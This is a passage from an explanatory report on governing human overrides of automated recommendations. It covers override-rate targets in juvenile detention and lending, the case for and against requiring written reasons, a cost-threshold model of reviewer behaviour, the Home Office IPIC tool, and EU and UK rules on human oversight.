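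The office therefore also needs to count overrides by type of case, across all reviewers, and send this second count to whoever can change the system. It could escalate a type of case once there are at least 20 overrides, at a rate at least twice the office's usual one, from at least five different reviewers, so that one person with an unusual opinion can't trigger the escalation alone. The count should include explained overrides, because whoever changes the system can learn from the reasons what to fix, while unexplained overrides would show only that people disagreed.

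*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for employers who want to comply with the European Union's AI Act, including whether a feedback mechanism carries reviewers' disagreements into system updates. Banks have a more developed version of this mechanism. Under European Banking Authority (EBA) guidelines, banks take overrides into account when they calibrate their estimates of how likely borrowers are to default. Tasche writes that if experts mostly move borrowers to worse grades, the bank should check whether the model underestimates the risk of default, and the experts' reasons may point to a risk factor that the model lacks.

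The owner should have a deadline to correct the fault, show that the recommendations were right, or turn them off for that type of case. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback for when reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the system, and on how long the fallback can run while developers fix the problem. At the grants office, reviewers might spend a month deciding self-employed cases without recommendations.

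Agreement among reviewers is a reason to investigate, but the reviewers may all have learned the same mistake from the same trainer. The ICO warns that reviewers' actions can introduce new errors into a system. Before retraining the model on the overrides, the owner should look at what happened to a sample of the applicants.

### Target rates and supervisor approval in juvenile detention

Many rules limit all overrides, whether or not the reviewer explains them. Some of the clearest examples come from juvenile detention in the United States. When the police bring in a young person, staff use a fixed scoring form to add up points for the alleged offence, past record and similar facts. The total determines whether the form recommends locking the person up until a court hearing, using an alternative such as home confinement, or releasing them. The form uses no learned model, and staff may override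 the result.

*Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (Steinhart, 2006), a guide for a reform programme run by the Annie E. Casey Foundation, gives target rates for overrides. The National Council on Crime and Delinquency, which designed some of the early risk assessment forms, proposed that staff detain no more than 15% of the young people whose scores qualify them for release or an alternative to detention. The programme's advisers generally suggested a maximum of 15 to 20%. Steinhart writes that the screening system needs immediate repairs if the rate exceeds 25%.

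Whether a county meets the target can depend on which denominator it uses. Suppose 100 young people arrive, 60 have scores below the threshold for detention, and staff detain 15 of those 60 anyway. The override rate is 25%, which is at the warning level. Dividing by all 100 would give 15%, which appears acceptable, so Steinhart insists on dividing by the 60. The county also has to define detention. Some places do not count a short stay in a cell, so their rates leave out some of the young people they lock up.

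These targets are advice from people who helped counties introduce the forms, not estimates of how many overrides are right. They limit only overrides that detain low-scoring people, which fits the programme's aim of reducing unnecessary detention. Steinhart describes overrides that release high-scoring people as rare.

A high override rate doesn't show who is at fault, either. Rates at new sites often started above 50%, and Steinhart's explanations range from staff who defied the process to parents who were slow to collect their children or refused to. In some counties, a medium score meant home confinement before any home confinement programme existed. Staff locked up young people with those scores by default, and disciplining the staff would not have given them an alternative.

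Steinhart recommends that staff record a specific reason, that a supervisor sign each override, and that managers monitor who overrides and why. "Minor is a danger to others" is too vague, but "minor threatens to harm others if released" is acceptable. Several sites lowered their override rates, but they used a mix of measures, so the drop can't be credited to any one measure. The Maryland Department of Juvenile Services' screening form has a space for the supervisor's name and approval, and it requires an explanation when staff select "other". It lists a parent's refusal or a full shelter separately as "non-discretionary" factors, which helps managers tell a reviewer's choices from circumstances that left little choice.

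Maricopa County, Arizona, provides some evidence on supervisor approval. From 28 April 2008, an officer who wanted to detain a young person with a score below the cutoff had to call the supervisor on duty and explain why. Rodriguez and Eells (2013), in *An Impact Evaluation of Three Strategies Created to Reduce Disproportionate Minority Contact*, examined records from 1999 to 2012 and interviewed staff. After the rule began, officers still detained about 35% of low-scoring young people each year, and 43% in 2012. Both figures are well above Steinhart's warning level.

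Most staff thought the rule had made little difference. One estimated that supervisors agreed with the officer 95% of the time, which could mean that supervisors approved almost anything or that officers called only when they had a strong case. Staff also described overrides as rare, but the records showed that officers detained more than a third of low scorers. The county therefore could not have relied on staff impressions to monitor the rule.

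The number of these detentions had been falling since 2001, long before the rule, and the study had no comparison county. The county also changed its scoring form and raised the cutoff from 12 to 15 points in September 2010, which changed who counted as a low scorer and may have contributed to the rise in 2012. From 2009, Latino youths were less likely than white youths to be detained on an override, but black youths remained more likely. Rodriguez and Eells consider the extra review worthwhile, but Eells worked for the county's probation department, and their figures give little reason to think a supervisor's signature alone greatly reduces overrides.

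Probation officers, who do this screening across Nebraska, had an override rate of 45% in 2013 and 2014, according to the Nebraska Supreme Court (2015). The advocacy group Voices for Children published figures for September 2013 to August 2014 that appear to describe the same screening. Of 1,191 detained young people, 578 had scored for release. Officers chose the reason "other" in 65.8% of the overrides, and the notes most often mentioned a fear that the young person would run away.

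That 578 is 48.5% of everyone detained, so it can't be compared with Steinhart's 25%, which is a share of those who qualified for release. The officers' reasons are more useful, because the forms that Steinhart describes already measure the risk of missing a court date. If so many Nebraska officers feared that people with low scores would flee, either the form underestimated that risk or the officers overestimated it. Outcomes for the people detained can't show which, because a young person who is locked up can't miss court. A pattern like this should go to the form's owner.

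McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, noted that little was known about how overrides affect the accuracy of such tools. A county that chose 15% over 25% therefore had little research to guide it.

### Target rates in lending

Lenders distinguish between low-side and high-side overrides. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023) defines a low-side override as one that treats an applicant more favourably than the lender's algorithm would, and a high-side override as one that treats an applicant less favourably. Low-side overrides expose the lender to bad loans, while high-side overrides mean it turns away people the model would accept, so a lender has reason to set separate limits.

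The override limits that people cite have weak support. The trade site BankersOnline told a reader that examiners were using a 10% guideline, but called this "the word on the street" and said it was not in their written procedures. In a forum thread on the same site, *pricing and uw exception management for fl purpose*, someone describes a bank that allowed 15% low-side and 10% high-side overrides during a six-month trial of automated underwriting. After comparing the loans with its expectations, the bank cut the limits to 10% and 5%. An anonymous anecdote can't establish that these were good limits, but it is sensible to start with a provisional limit and revise it once results are available.

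Official American guidance has been less specific. In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, named "excessive overrides" as a misuse of credit scores. It told banks to review how overridden loans performed, but the main text did not say how many overrides were excessive. The OCC withdrew this guidance in April 2026 through *Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and a third regulator jointly issued the replacement, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It sets no limit on overrides, is not enforceable, and does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

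In 2006, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulators, required banks to name the people responsible for approving overrides of a model's ratings and to track the performance of those overrides separately. The requirement, which Tasche quotes, also covers cases where staff altered the model's inputs, so a loan officer can't avoid the tracking by editing the data.

Tasche proposes deriving a limit on overrides from the model's accuracy. If experts override only to correct mistakes, they should not need to override more often than the model is wrong. He sorts the grades into "safe" and "risky" and counts a borrower as misclassified if a safe one defaults or a risky one doesn't. Suppose a model rates 200 of 1,000 borrowers risky and the other 800 safe, and 35 of the risky borrowers and 15 of the safe ones default. The model has misclassified the 165 risky borrowers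 who didn't default and the 15 safe ones who did, or 180 in total, so the limit is 18%.

The limit is generous because it compares the model with perfect foresight. Many of the 165 risky borrowers who repaid were risky and got lucky, and no expert could have picked out all the others in advance. An override rate of 30% would therefore suggest a problem, perhaps that the model's estimates have drifted. Even at a rate of 10%, experts might be overriding the wrong ratings. To find out, the bank has to compare the accuracy of the ratings before and after the overrides, over enough borrowers that a few unlucky defaults don't change the result.

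## The case for requiring a reason for every override

A bank can check the ratings its experts changed against later defaults without asking for their reasons. Supporters of requiring written reasons think this is not enough, because results can take years to arrive and a rejected applicant wants an explanation now. They also argue that unrecorded discretion hides favouritism, that writing a reason makes reviewers think, and that the reasons show where the system goes wrong. People tend to make these arguments together, but each one requires a different kind of reason, written for a different reader.

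Suppose the grants office's model recommends approving a man's application for emergency housing money. The reviewer refuses the application because a tenancy agreement in the file lists a second adult whose income the man did not declare.

### An explanation for the person affected

The man would have had the money if the reviewer had followed the recommendation. He can contest the refusal only if he knows the grounds for it. If the second adult moved out in January, he can prove it once someone tells him that the tenancy agreement was the problem. If the only reason he gets is "professional judgement", he doesn't know what to dispute. On this view, the office owes him an explanation even if explaining doesn't make its reviewers more accurate.

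He needs plain language, the facts that counted against him and instructions for appealing. Canada's federal government has a similar rule. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, since amended, requires departments to give people a meaningful explanation of how and why they reached a decision. For higher-impact systems, the explanation must accompany any refusal of a benefit or service and include instructions for challenging the refusal. The directive also applies when the system only assists an officer who makes the final decision, according to the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

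This duty covers every refusal, including those that follow the recommendation. An override still strengthens the applicant's claim, because the office's own system recommended paying him.

### A record that auditors can compare

Favouritism rarely shows in a single file. Suppose a reviewer approves a neighbour's application against the recommendation and writes "employer's letter confirms job loss". The letter is genuine and the reason is accurate, so an auditor will notice something wrong only after finding that the same reviewer refused ten other applicants with similar letters.

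The auditor therefore needs each reason to carry the reviewer's name and to be easy to compare with others, which favours codes over written explanations. Counts alone can reveal a pattern, as they did with Kentucky's judges, but a reviewer who recorded no reasons can then come up with an explanation that fits it. A reviewer who records a reason on the day of the decision is committed to it, and must later explain, for example, why an employer's letter was enough in March but not in April.

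Reasons for overrides reveal only part of a reviewer's bias. The Federal Reserve and the OCC warned in their 2011 guidance on models that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans made will override the model's refusals but accept its mistaken approvals. To find those approvals, an auditor has to examine recommendations the officer accepted.

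### A pause before the decision

Some supporters value the requirement more for its effect on the reviewer than for what auditors learn from it. A reviewer who wants to refuse an application because it "feels wrong" has to put the reason into writing. If nothing comes to mind, the reviewer may go back to the file or accept the recommendation after all.

For this purpose, the reviewer should have to write a sentence explaining the override in their own words before the decision takes effect. Choosing a code from a list requires little thought, and an explanation written afterward can't improve the decision. Nobody else needs to read the sentence, although the possibility that someone will may make the reviewer more careful.

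If the requirement leads a reviewer to abandon a bad override, the log will record only an ordinary acceptance. To measure this effect, the office would have to compare decisions made with and without the requirement, as some experiments have done.

Researchers who study business forecasting also recommend written reasons. They study how managers adjust statistical forecasts, such as next month's sales of a product, before the company uses them. *Against Your Better Judgment?* uses a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies to examine whether organisations followed principles that 40 experts had published in 2001. It concludes that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they limited managers' adjustments, required written justifications for them and checked how they turned out. A survey of current practice can show that few companies do these things, but it can't isolate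 the effect of the written justification.

According to *Judgmental adjustments*, in OTexts' forecasting textbook, managers change forecasts far more often than they should, partly because changing a forecast makes it feel like their own. Adjustments help when the manager knows something important that the model lacks, such as a planned promotion, but small adjustments, especially upward ones, tend to make forecasts worse. The textbook recommends documenting and justifying each adjustment because this makes overriding harder and helps prevent unnecessary changes.

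Requiring a reason can prevent overrides by making people think or by making overriding more work. Thinking should weed out hunches in particular, since they are hard to put into words. The extra work can also discourage a tired reviewer who is right. Supporters would answer that someone with a sound reason can write it down in ten seconds, so the work falls mainly on people who have none.

The textbook's own example is Australia's Tourism Forecasting Committee, whose members came from government and industry. Experts adjusted the model's forecasts by consensus in two rounds, but the published forecasts of domestic tourism were still too high. Discussion did not remove the optimism, so the example is a better argument for limiting adjustments than for requiring more explanation of them.

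### Evidence about the system

The people who maintain the grants model need to know that it took the man's household size from his application form and ignored his tenancy agreement. Forty such entries would justify an investigation, as the overrides for self-employed applicants did.

The 2011 American guidance made this argument to banks. It described overrides as a sign that the model "is not performing as intended or has limitations", and told banks to track how overrides turned out and evaluate the reasons for them. It added that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, often meant the model needed revision. Counts and outcomes can show that a model performs badly, and the reasons help its developers decide what to change.

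For the man's refusal, useful entries for the four purposes might look like this:

| Reader | Entry |
|---|---|
| The applicant | "Your tenancy agreement lists a second adult. We need that person's income before we can approve a grant. You can appeal." |
| An auditor | Code "undeclared household income"; tenancy agreement, page 2 |
| The reviewer, before deciding | "The agreement is a year old, so I rang the landlord, who confirmed that both adults still live there." |
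| The model's owner | "The model used the household size on the form and ignored the tenancy agreement." |

A reviewer with one text box will probably write only one of these. A benefits office has to send the applicant a letter anyway, so its reviewers could draft the letter's main sentence before confirming the decision and add a code for the auditor and the model's owner. A warehouse that adjusts sales forecasts has no applicant to write to, so it can just ask reviewers what the model missed.

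### Which rules require a reason

New Jersey has one of the plainest duties to explain an override. After the police arrest someone on a warrant, the state's pretrial services staff assess the person's risk and recommend to the court whether and how to release them, according to Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022). The recommendation depends on a risk score, but some charges, such as escape and carjacking, lead to a recommendation against release whatever the score, according to the New Jersey Courts. The judge decides, but if an order on the method or conditions of release goes against the recommendation, the court must explain why in the document that authorises the release, according to Justia's *2021 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2021). The provision sets no consequence for judges who repeatedly depart from recommendations.

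A missing explanation can have consequences in a single case. In *State v. Baker* (2017), a New Jersey trial court did not write down its reasons for departing from a pretrial services recommendation of detention. The prosecution appealed, and on 1 June 2017 the state's Supreme Court sent the case back for a written explanation. An appeal court had already ruled on 11 April, so the explanation came at least seven weeks after the trial court's decision. It would tell the prosecution how the court justified the departure, but it came too late to make the judge think before departing from the recommendation.

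Managers of money market funds, which invest in short-term debt, must rate the credit quality of what they buy. The UK text in Better Regulation's *Article 7 Overrides* lets them override the result of their own rating method only in exceptional circumstances and for an objective reason. They must document the decision, the reason and the person responsible. The article has no rule about repeated overrides, but weekly overrides would be hard to justify as exceptional.

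European banking law focuses more on the person making the override. Some banks use their own ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital they must hold, so an expert who improves a borrower's rating can reduce the capital held against the loan. Article 172(3) of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), the Capital Requirements Regulation, requires banks to document when staff may override a rating and who may approve an override. The version that applied in the UK in January 2024 also required banks to document each override and the people responsible, and to analyse how the affected loans performed. This analysis had to include the performance of loans whose ratings a particular person had overridden.

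The article does not expressly require anyone to record a reason. The EBA's guidelines come closer. Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, a wiki page that restates them, says a third party should be able to understand and replicate the rating from the bank's documentation. That would be difficult if the expert had not written down why the rating changed.

Article 172(3) therefore deals with repeated overrides by having the bank check each person's results. The quality of an expert's reasons would not affect how well they did in this analysis. The article does not specify what the bank should do about an expert who is usually right but explains nothing, or one who writes excellent reasons for bad decisions.

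The 2011 American guidance treated a high override rate mainly as evidence against the model. Two banks with the same records could therefore respond differently to many overrides, one by questioning the expert and the other by rebuilding the model. The OCC rescinded this guidance too in April 2026. The replacement on the Federal Reserve's website does not mention overrides and says only that documentation can help a bank track "recommendations, responses, and exceptions". A bank may still decide to collect reasons, but the guidance no longer tells it to evaluate them.

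Canada has rules on explaining refusals but requires less for overrides. Its 2023 directive obliges departments to document the decisions of their automated systems, but it has no separate rule on recording why an officer overrode one. Departments must also complete a questionnaire about each system. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a yes-or-no question on whether the department has a process to log overrides. That question does not cover the reasons for overrides or officers who override repeatedly. Other questions cover whether the records identify the system version and the authorised decision-maker, and whether user feedback informs updates.

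Under the scoring rules in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department that has no override log, and so answers "no" to the question about overrides, may lose nothing. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points for safeguards gets a 15% reduction in its risk score, which determines how strict its other obligations are. It can miss 15 points and still qualify.

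In its audit toolkit, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects organisations to log when a human reviewer overrides an AI decision, "including the reasons why", and lists this log among the ways to show that human review is meaningful. People in the UK have a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and a reviewer who approves everything without thinking does not protect that right. An override with a good reason is evidence that the reviewer is assessing the AI's decisions.

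The toolkit also asks organisations to log reviewers' decisions and what they considered when making them, to guard against errors that reviewers introduce. An organisation that logged only the reasons for overrides would meet the narrower expectation but not this one.

The toolkit presents these regulator's expectations as ways to meet its standards, not as statutory requirements. It does not specify how many overrides would trigger its process for reopening a rogue reviewer's decisions. It suggests testing reviewers with deliberately misleading information.

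None of these rules requires an organisation to escalate a reviewer's repeated unexplained overrides. The per-person analysis in European banking law and the ICO's process for a rogue reviewer come closest, but an office that wants a threshold, such as 11 missing reasons in 50 overrides, has to supply its own justification.

### What the case assumes

The arguments about favouritism and faulty systems hold only if somebody reads the reasons. At 200 entries a day, one person could read the grants office's 1,000 reasons in a week. That is little work, but it has to be assigned to someone with the authority to question a reviewer or change the model. The argument that giving reasons makes reviewers think holds even if nobody reads them. The applicant benefits only if the office sends him the explanation.

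The case also depends on reviewers giving their real reasons. If the reviewer refused the man out of dislike and cited the tenancy agreement as an excuse, the man could prove that the second adult had moved out and still be refused with a new excuse. A false reason can also lead the model's owner to look for a fault that does not exist. Reviewers with something to hide have the strongest motive to invent an acceptable reason, so an auditor looking for favouritism can't assume that any single entry is true.

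To improve decisions, the requirement must prevent more harmful overrides than useful ones, or at least more harm than benefit. In the car-price experiment, participants made about 208 harmful overrides and 97 useful ones per 1,000 decisions. If having to write a reason had stopped one in ten of each, even without making anyone think more carefully, it would have prevented about 21 errors and 10 corrections, and accuracy would have risen by about one percentage point.

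The result changes if reviewers are usually right. Suppose that 600 of the grants office's 1,000 overrides are correct and 400 are mistaken. Stopping one in ten of each would lose 60 good decisions to prevent 40 bad ones. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the requirement would have to stop bad overrides at one and a half times the rate of good ones to break even. Critics of requiring reasons only for overrides say the main defect is that a reviewer under pressure can avoid the typing by accepting the recommendation. If wrongly refusing a family does more harm than wrongly paying a grant, losing even a few overrides that would have correctly turned refusals into approvals could do more harm than the requirement prevents.

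## The case against burdening only the override

Where an office requires reasons only for overrides, a reviewer must write an explanation to reject a recommendation but can accept one with a click. Critics say that reviewers who are short of time will then accept recommendations they would have rejected if both choices took the same effort. Even a conscientious reviewer at the grants office, with 30 applications left at four o'clock, may accept a doubtful recommendation to leave time to read the next file properly.

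Burdening only the override hurts the people the system gets wrong. The woman whose job ended in March got her grant only because a reviewer overrode the recommendation to refuse it, so anything that makes overriding harder weakens the protection she relied on.

Critics also object to the double standard of requiring reasons for overrides but not for acceptances, since a mistaken acceptance can do as much harm as a mistaken override. In the car-price experiment, about two in five of the participants' errors were acceptances of wrong advice, and a rule about overrides would not have required participants to explain any of them.

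### When an override is worth the effort

A short calculation shows roughly how large the effect could be. A reviewer has to answer yes or no and thinks the recommendation has probability *p* of being wrong. *L* is how bad a wrong decision of either kind feels to the reviewer, and *c* is how burdensome it feels to explain an override, both measured in a common unit such as minutes of work.

Accepting the recommendation has an expected cost of *pL*. Overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L* + *c*, because the reviewer may be wrong and has to write the explanation either way. The reviewer overrides only if that is the smaller cost:

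**(1 − p)L + c < pL, which means p > 1/2 + c/(2L)**

If no explanation is required, *c* is zero and the reviewer overrides whenever the recommendation seems more likely wrong than right. If *c* is 0.2*L*, the threshold for overriding rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so a reviewer who is 55% sure that the model is wrong to refuse a grant will let the refusal stand.

If a reviewer accurately estimates the probability that each override is correct, the overrides lost at this threshold are only slightly more likely to be correct than wrong. If 200 of the office's 1,000 overrides have probabilities between 0.5 and 0.6, with an average of 0.55, dropping them would lose 110 correct overrides and prevent 90 wrong ones, so the office would make 20 more wrong decisions a year out of 10,000.

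The harm is larger when *c* is large compared with *L*. If an explanation takes two minutes, *c* = 0.2*L* means that the reviewer would work at most ten minutes to avoid a wrong decision. A reviewer who would work two hours has a threshold of 0.508, so the requirement hardly affects them. For a reviewer under so much pressure that they would work only two and a half minutes, the threshold is 0.9. A reviewer who would work no longer than the explanation takes will never override. The argument is therefore strongest for overloaded or indifferent reviewers, and a mistake may harm the applicant far more than it bothers the reviewer.

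Escalation raises *c* further. If an override also carries a 10% chance of a review that the reviewer dreads as much as making a wrong decision, *c* rises from 0.2*L* to 0.3*L* and the threshold rises to 0.65. Even when a rule escalates only unexplained overrides, a reviewer who gives a reason still bears some of that risk if they doubt that the quality officer will accept the reason as specific.

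The effort of explaining overrides can also discourage reviewers from looking for mistakes. Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong and reading the file always reveals which. If overrides need no explanation, reading is worthwhile when its burden on the reviewer is below 0.1*L*, the expected loss from accepting without reading. If explaining each override adds a burden of 0.2*L*, reading is worthwhile only when its own burden is below 0.08*L*. A reviewer who stops reading files will miss obvious errors as well as doubtful ones, so the harm extends beyond close calls.

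The calculation so far treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad for the reviewer, but people can blame the system for a wrong acceptance. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that staff may avoid overriding a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct. If a mistaken override is twice as bad for the reviewer as a mistaken acceptance, the threshold is already 0.67 without any requirement to write reasons.

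Supporters of requiring reasons for overrides can use the same point. A reason written at the time protects a reviewer whose override turns out badly, because it shows that the decision was defensible on the facts in the file. Suppose a mistaken acceptance places a burden of 1 on the reviewer and a mistaken override places a burden of 2. If a written reason reduces the 2 to 1.2 but adds 0.2 for the effort of writing it, the threshold for overriding falls from 0.67 to 0.64, and the requirement makes overrides slightly more common. Whether this happens in practice depends on how managers treat people whose explained overrides go wrong.

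### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office's IPIC tool ("Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases") has the asymmetry that critics describe. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about the tool, including training materials, in 2024 after a year of requests. According to the group's article *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The group asks what would stop staff with "punishing targets and casework backlogs" from approving recommendations without thinking, since that is much less work.

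Privacy International considers the stakes high. It writes that the training materials mention recommendations about deportations, immigration bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit stay. It also notes that Home Office records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. A tool that uses such records will make some bad recommendations, which staff need to reject.

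Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, which Privacy International sees as another push towards accepting. The longer period might discourage rejections if officials worry that someone will reverse them later, or encourage rejections because a mistake is easy to undo.

On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second system, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) says that unclear guidance and "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It argues that human review is inadequate and that the Home Office may in some cases be letting the tools make decisions alone, in breach of data protection law.

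The Home Office described the tool in an earlier dispute over what it had to disclose, and the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) quotes that description at length. The Home Office says that IPIC uses no trained model, does no profiling and returns its suggestions in order of priority. It also says that it encourages staff to reject any action they think inappropriate, and that the tool only suggests which case a caseworker should move forward, not whether to grant an application or bail.

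The ICO accepted this account after reading the unredacted documents, rejecting the requester's argument that the training guide pointed to a wider use. This supports the Home Office's description of what the tool does. But the ICO was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, and it ruled nine months before Privacy International complained, so the ruling does not address the complaint about inadequate human review. At the end of May 2026, Privacy International's page on the complaint reported no decision from the regulator.

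The Home Office made one further point that bears directly on the calculation. Accepting a recommendation in IPIC does not carry out the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems. Acceptance therefore has a cost of its own. If that cost is *a*, the threshold becomes:

**p > 1/2 + (c − a)/(2L)**

If entering the action takes as long as explaining a rejection, the two burdens cancel out and the threshold returns to 0.5. If it takes longer, the reviewer has a reason to reject. The Home Office's statement doesn't include times for either task. Entering the action has neither effect if a colleague does it, or if the caseworker would have to enter some other action after a rejection.

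### Design and behaviour

The disclosures about IPIC are good evidence of what the software requires, but they don't establish that caseworkers accept bad recommendations because of those requirements. Privacy International's article gives no figures on how often staff accept recommendations, how long they take or how many accepted recommendations were wrong. The Home Office's user guide encourages staff to reject recommendations, but that doesn't show that they do. The department sets no targets for acceptances or rejections, but a target for the number of completed cases would be enough to create the time pressure that Privacy International describes.

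An acceptance rate alone would not show whether people review recommendations carefully. TechDispatch reports that an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have agreed so often because the recommendations were good or because they did not check them carefully.

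Pressure to work fast can also lead people to accept recommendations carelessly, even when they don't have to type a reason for overriding them. TechDispatch describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without checking them properly, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. If IPIC's caseworkers are under similar pressure, removing the explanation box might change little.

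The Home Office could test whether the explanation box changes what caseworkers do by removing it for a randomly chosen half of them for three months and comparing how often the two groups reject recommendations. Experienced staff could then judge a sample of both groups' cases without knowing what IPIC recommended or what the caseworker chose. If the group without the box rejected more recommendations and the additional rejections were mostly sound, Privacy International would have strong evidence that the box discourages sound rejections. According to the ICO, the Home Office already checks a random sample of data from its rules each year, but that check doesn't measure the box's effect on caseworkers.

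### Compatibility with the law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and, where appropriate and proportionate, disregard, override or reverse an output. The Act does not bind the Home Office.

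These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 neither requires nor forbids a reason for each override. A reviewer who has to pick a code and type a line of text can still override, especially if the decision takes effect even when the field is blank. Requiring a manager's approval first is harder to reconcile with the article, because the reviewer can then only propose an override. An interface that makes accepting much easier than rejecting also fits badly with the provision on automation bias. A provider could reasonably defend asking for a reason that takes ten seconds to enter, but would struggle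 to defend a page-long form.

TechDispatch, which offers no legal interpretation, accepts that reviewers might have to explain why they reject an output. But it also says they can exercise real control only if they don't fear explicit or implicit consequences from their employer for overriding. An office can satisfy both points by asking for only a short reason and keeping the first response to a missing one mild. If reviewers learn that three overrides in a week lead to an awkward meeting, they will have little authority to override in practice.

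UK law treats a decision as fully automated if no person is meaningfully involved, so token involvement doesn't count. If such a decision significantly affects someone, the organisation must let that person contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions, with a consultation open until 29 May (summarised in Inside Privacy, 2026, a blog by the law firm Covington). The draft interprets the Data (Use and Access) Act, which in the ICO's words replaced "a prohibition with exceptions" with "a right of challenge with safeguards".

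Under the draft, involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer takes an active part and has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A written reason for an override is good evidence of active involvement, so requiring one is compatible with the draft. But the requirement provides that evidence only for overrides, where the reviewer's independence is already fairly clear. The grants office could show the regulator reasons for its 1,000 overrides but none for its 9,000 acceptances, which reviewers might have rubber-stamped. If having to type a reason for each override also leads reviewers to accept without reading, the requirement makes their involvement in those decisions less meaningful.

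The ICO has reason to look closely at acceptances. Alongside the draft, it published a report on recruitment based partly on voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers. According to Inside Privacy, many said their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that often nobody was meaningfully involved. The report shows that when an employer describes a tool as advisory, this is weak evidence that people check its output, though the report is not evidence about the effect of requiring reasons.

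The draft may not cover IPIC. It excludes systems that only apply rules a person has already set, such as a payment terminal that declines certain types of card. The Home Office could argue that IPIC is such a system. Privacy International could reply that the draft's broad definition of a decision includes outcomes that may affect what an organisation does about a person, and that putting someone at the top of an enforcement list is such an outcome.

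### Other ways to ask for reasons

An office that wants reasons without discouraging overrides has several options. The figures below are based on the grants office's 10,000 recommendations and 1,000 overrides a year. They assume that any reason takes two minutes and places a burden of 0.2*L* on the reviewer. For simplicity, they also assume that the number of overrides stays the same under every rule.

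| When the reviewer gives a reason | Threshold for overriding | Reasons a year | Hours of writing | Override reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every override | 0.60 | 1,000 | 33 | 1,000 |
| Every decision | 0.50 | 10,000 | 333 | 1,000 |
| Random 10% of all decisions | 0.50 | 1,000 | 33 | 100 |
| Random 50% of overrides and 5% of acceptances | 0.545 | 950 | 32 | 500 |
| Every override, but later | Between 0.50 and 0.60 | 1,000 | 33 | 1,000 |

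Requiring a reason for every decision reduces the advantage of accepting, but it takes ten times as much writing as requiring reasons only for overrides. Reading all the reasons would take 50 working days at 200 a day. The advantage disappears, and the threshold returns to 0.5, only if both kinds of reason take equal effort. A reviewer who accepts can often copy the system's explanation in a few seconds, while one who overrides has to write a new one. If a reason for accepting takes a quarter of the effort of a reason for overriding, the threshold is still 0.575.

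Supporters of override reasons reply that the extra 9,000 entries would mostly repeat what the log already contains. An auditor can check the grounds for an acceptance in the system's output and the data behind it, without asking the reviewer. Supporters add that 300 more hours of typing would leave reviewers less time to read files. The critics' best answer is that the reviewer may have had different grounds from the system's, and that copying the system's grounds doesn't show that the reviewer opened the file.

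Requiring reasons for a random sample of both overrides and acceptances takes no more writing than the present rule. If the software samples both at the same rate, reviewers can't reduce their chance of having to write a reason by accepting. The software must not reveal that it has picked a case until the reviewer has confirmed the decision. It should also require a reason whichever way the reviewer decided, so that nobody can avoid giving one by switching. The office would get about 900 reasons for acceptances, enough to learn whether its reviewers can usually say why they agreed.

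Sampling would leave a much thinner record of overrides. Each of the 20 reviewers would explain about five a year, so it would take four years to collect the 20 or so that an auditor needs for even a weak test of one person's habits. Supporters of override reasons would add that a sample misses most of the entries that could reveal a fault in the model. A fault that causes 40 overrides would produce about four reasons, compared with 40 under the full rule. Sampling half of the overrides would produce about 20 and raise the threshold only to 0.545, which may be a better compromise for an office that uses reasons mainly to repair its model. Under any of these sampling rules, the office would still have to explain every refusal to the applicant.

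Letting reviewers override now and explain later helps most when the pressure is temporary. People also tend to give less weight to a chore they can put off. If the delay makes writing a reason feel half as burdensome, the threshold for overriding falls from 0.6 to 0.55. Delaying the explanation does little for reviewers whose backlog never clears, because the unwritten reasons become another backlog.

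Supporters of requiring a reason at the time of an override object that a reason given later can't stop a bad override. This objection is stronger for the grants office, where most decisions can wait two minutes, than for urgent decisions.

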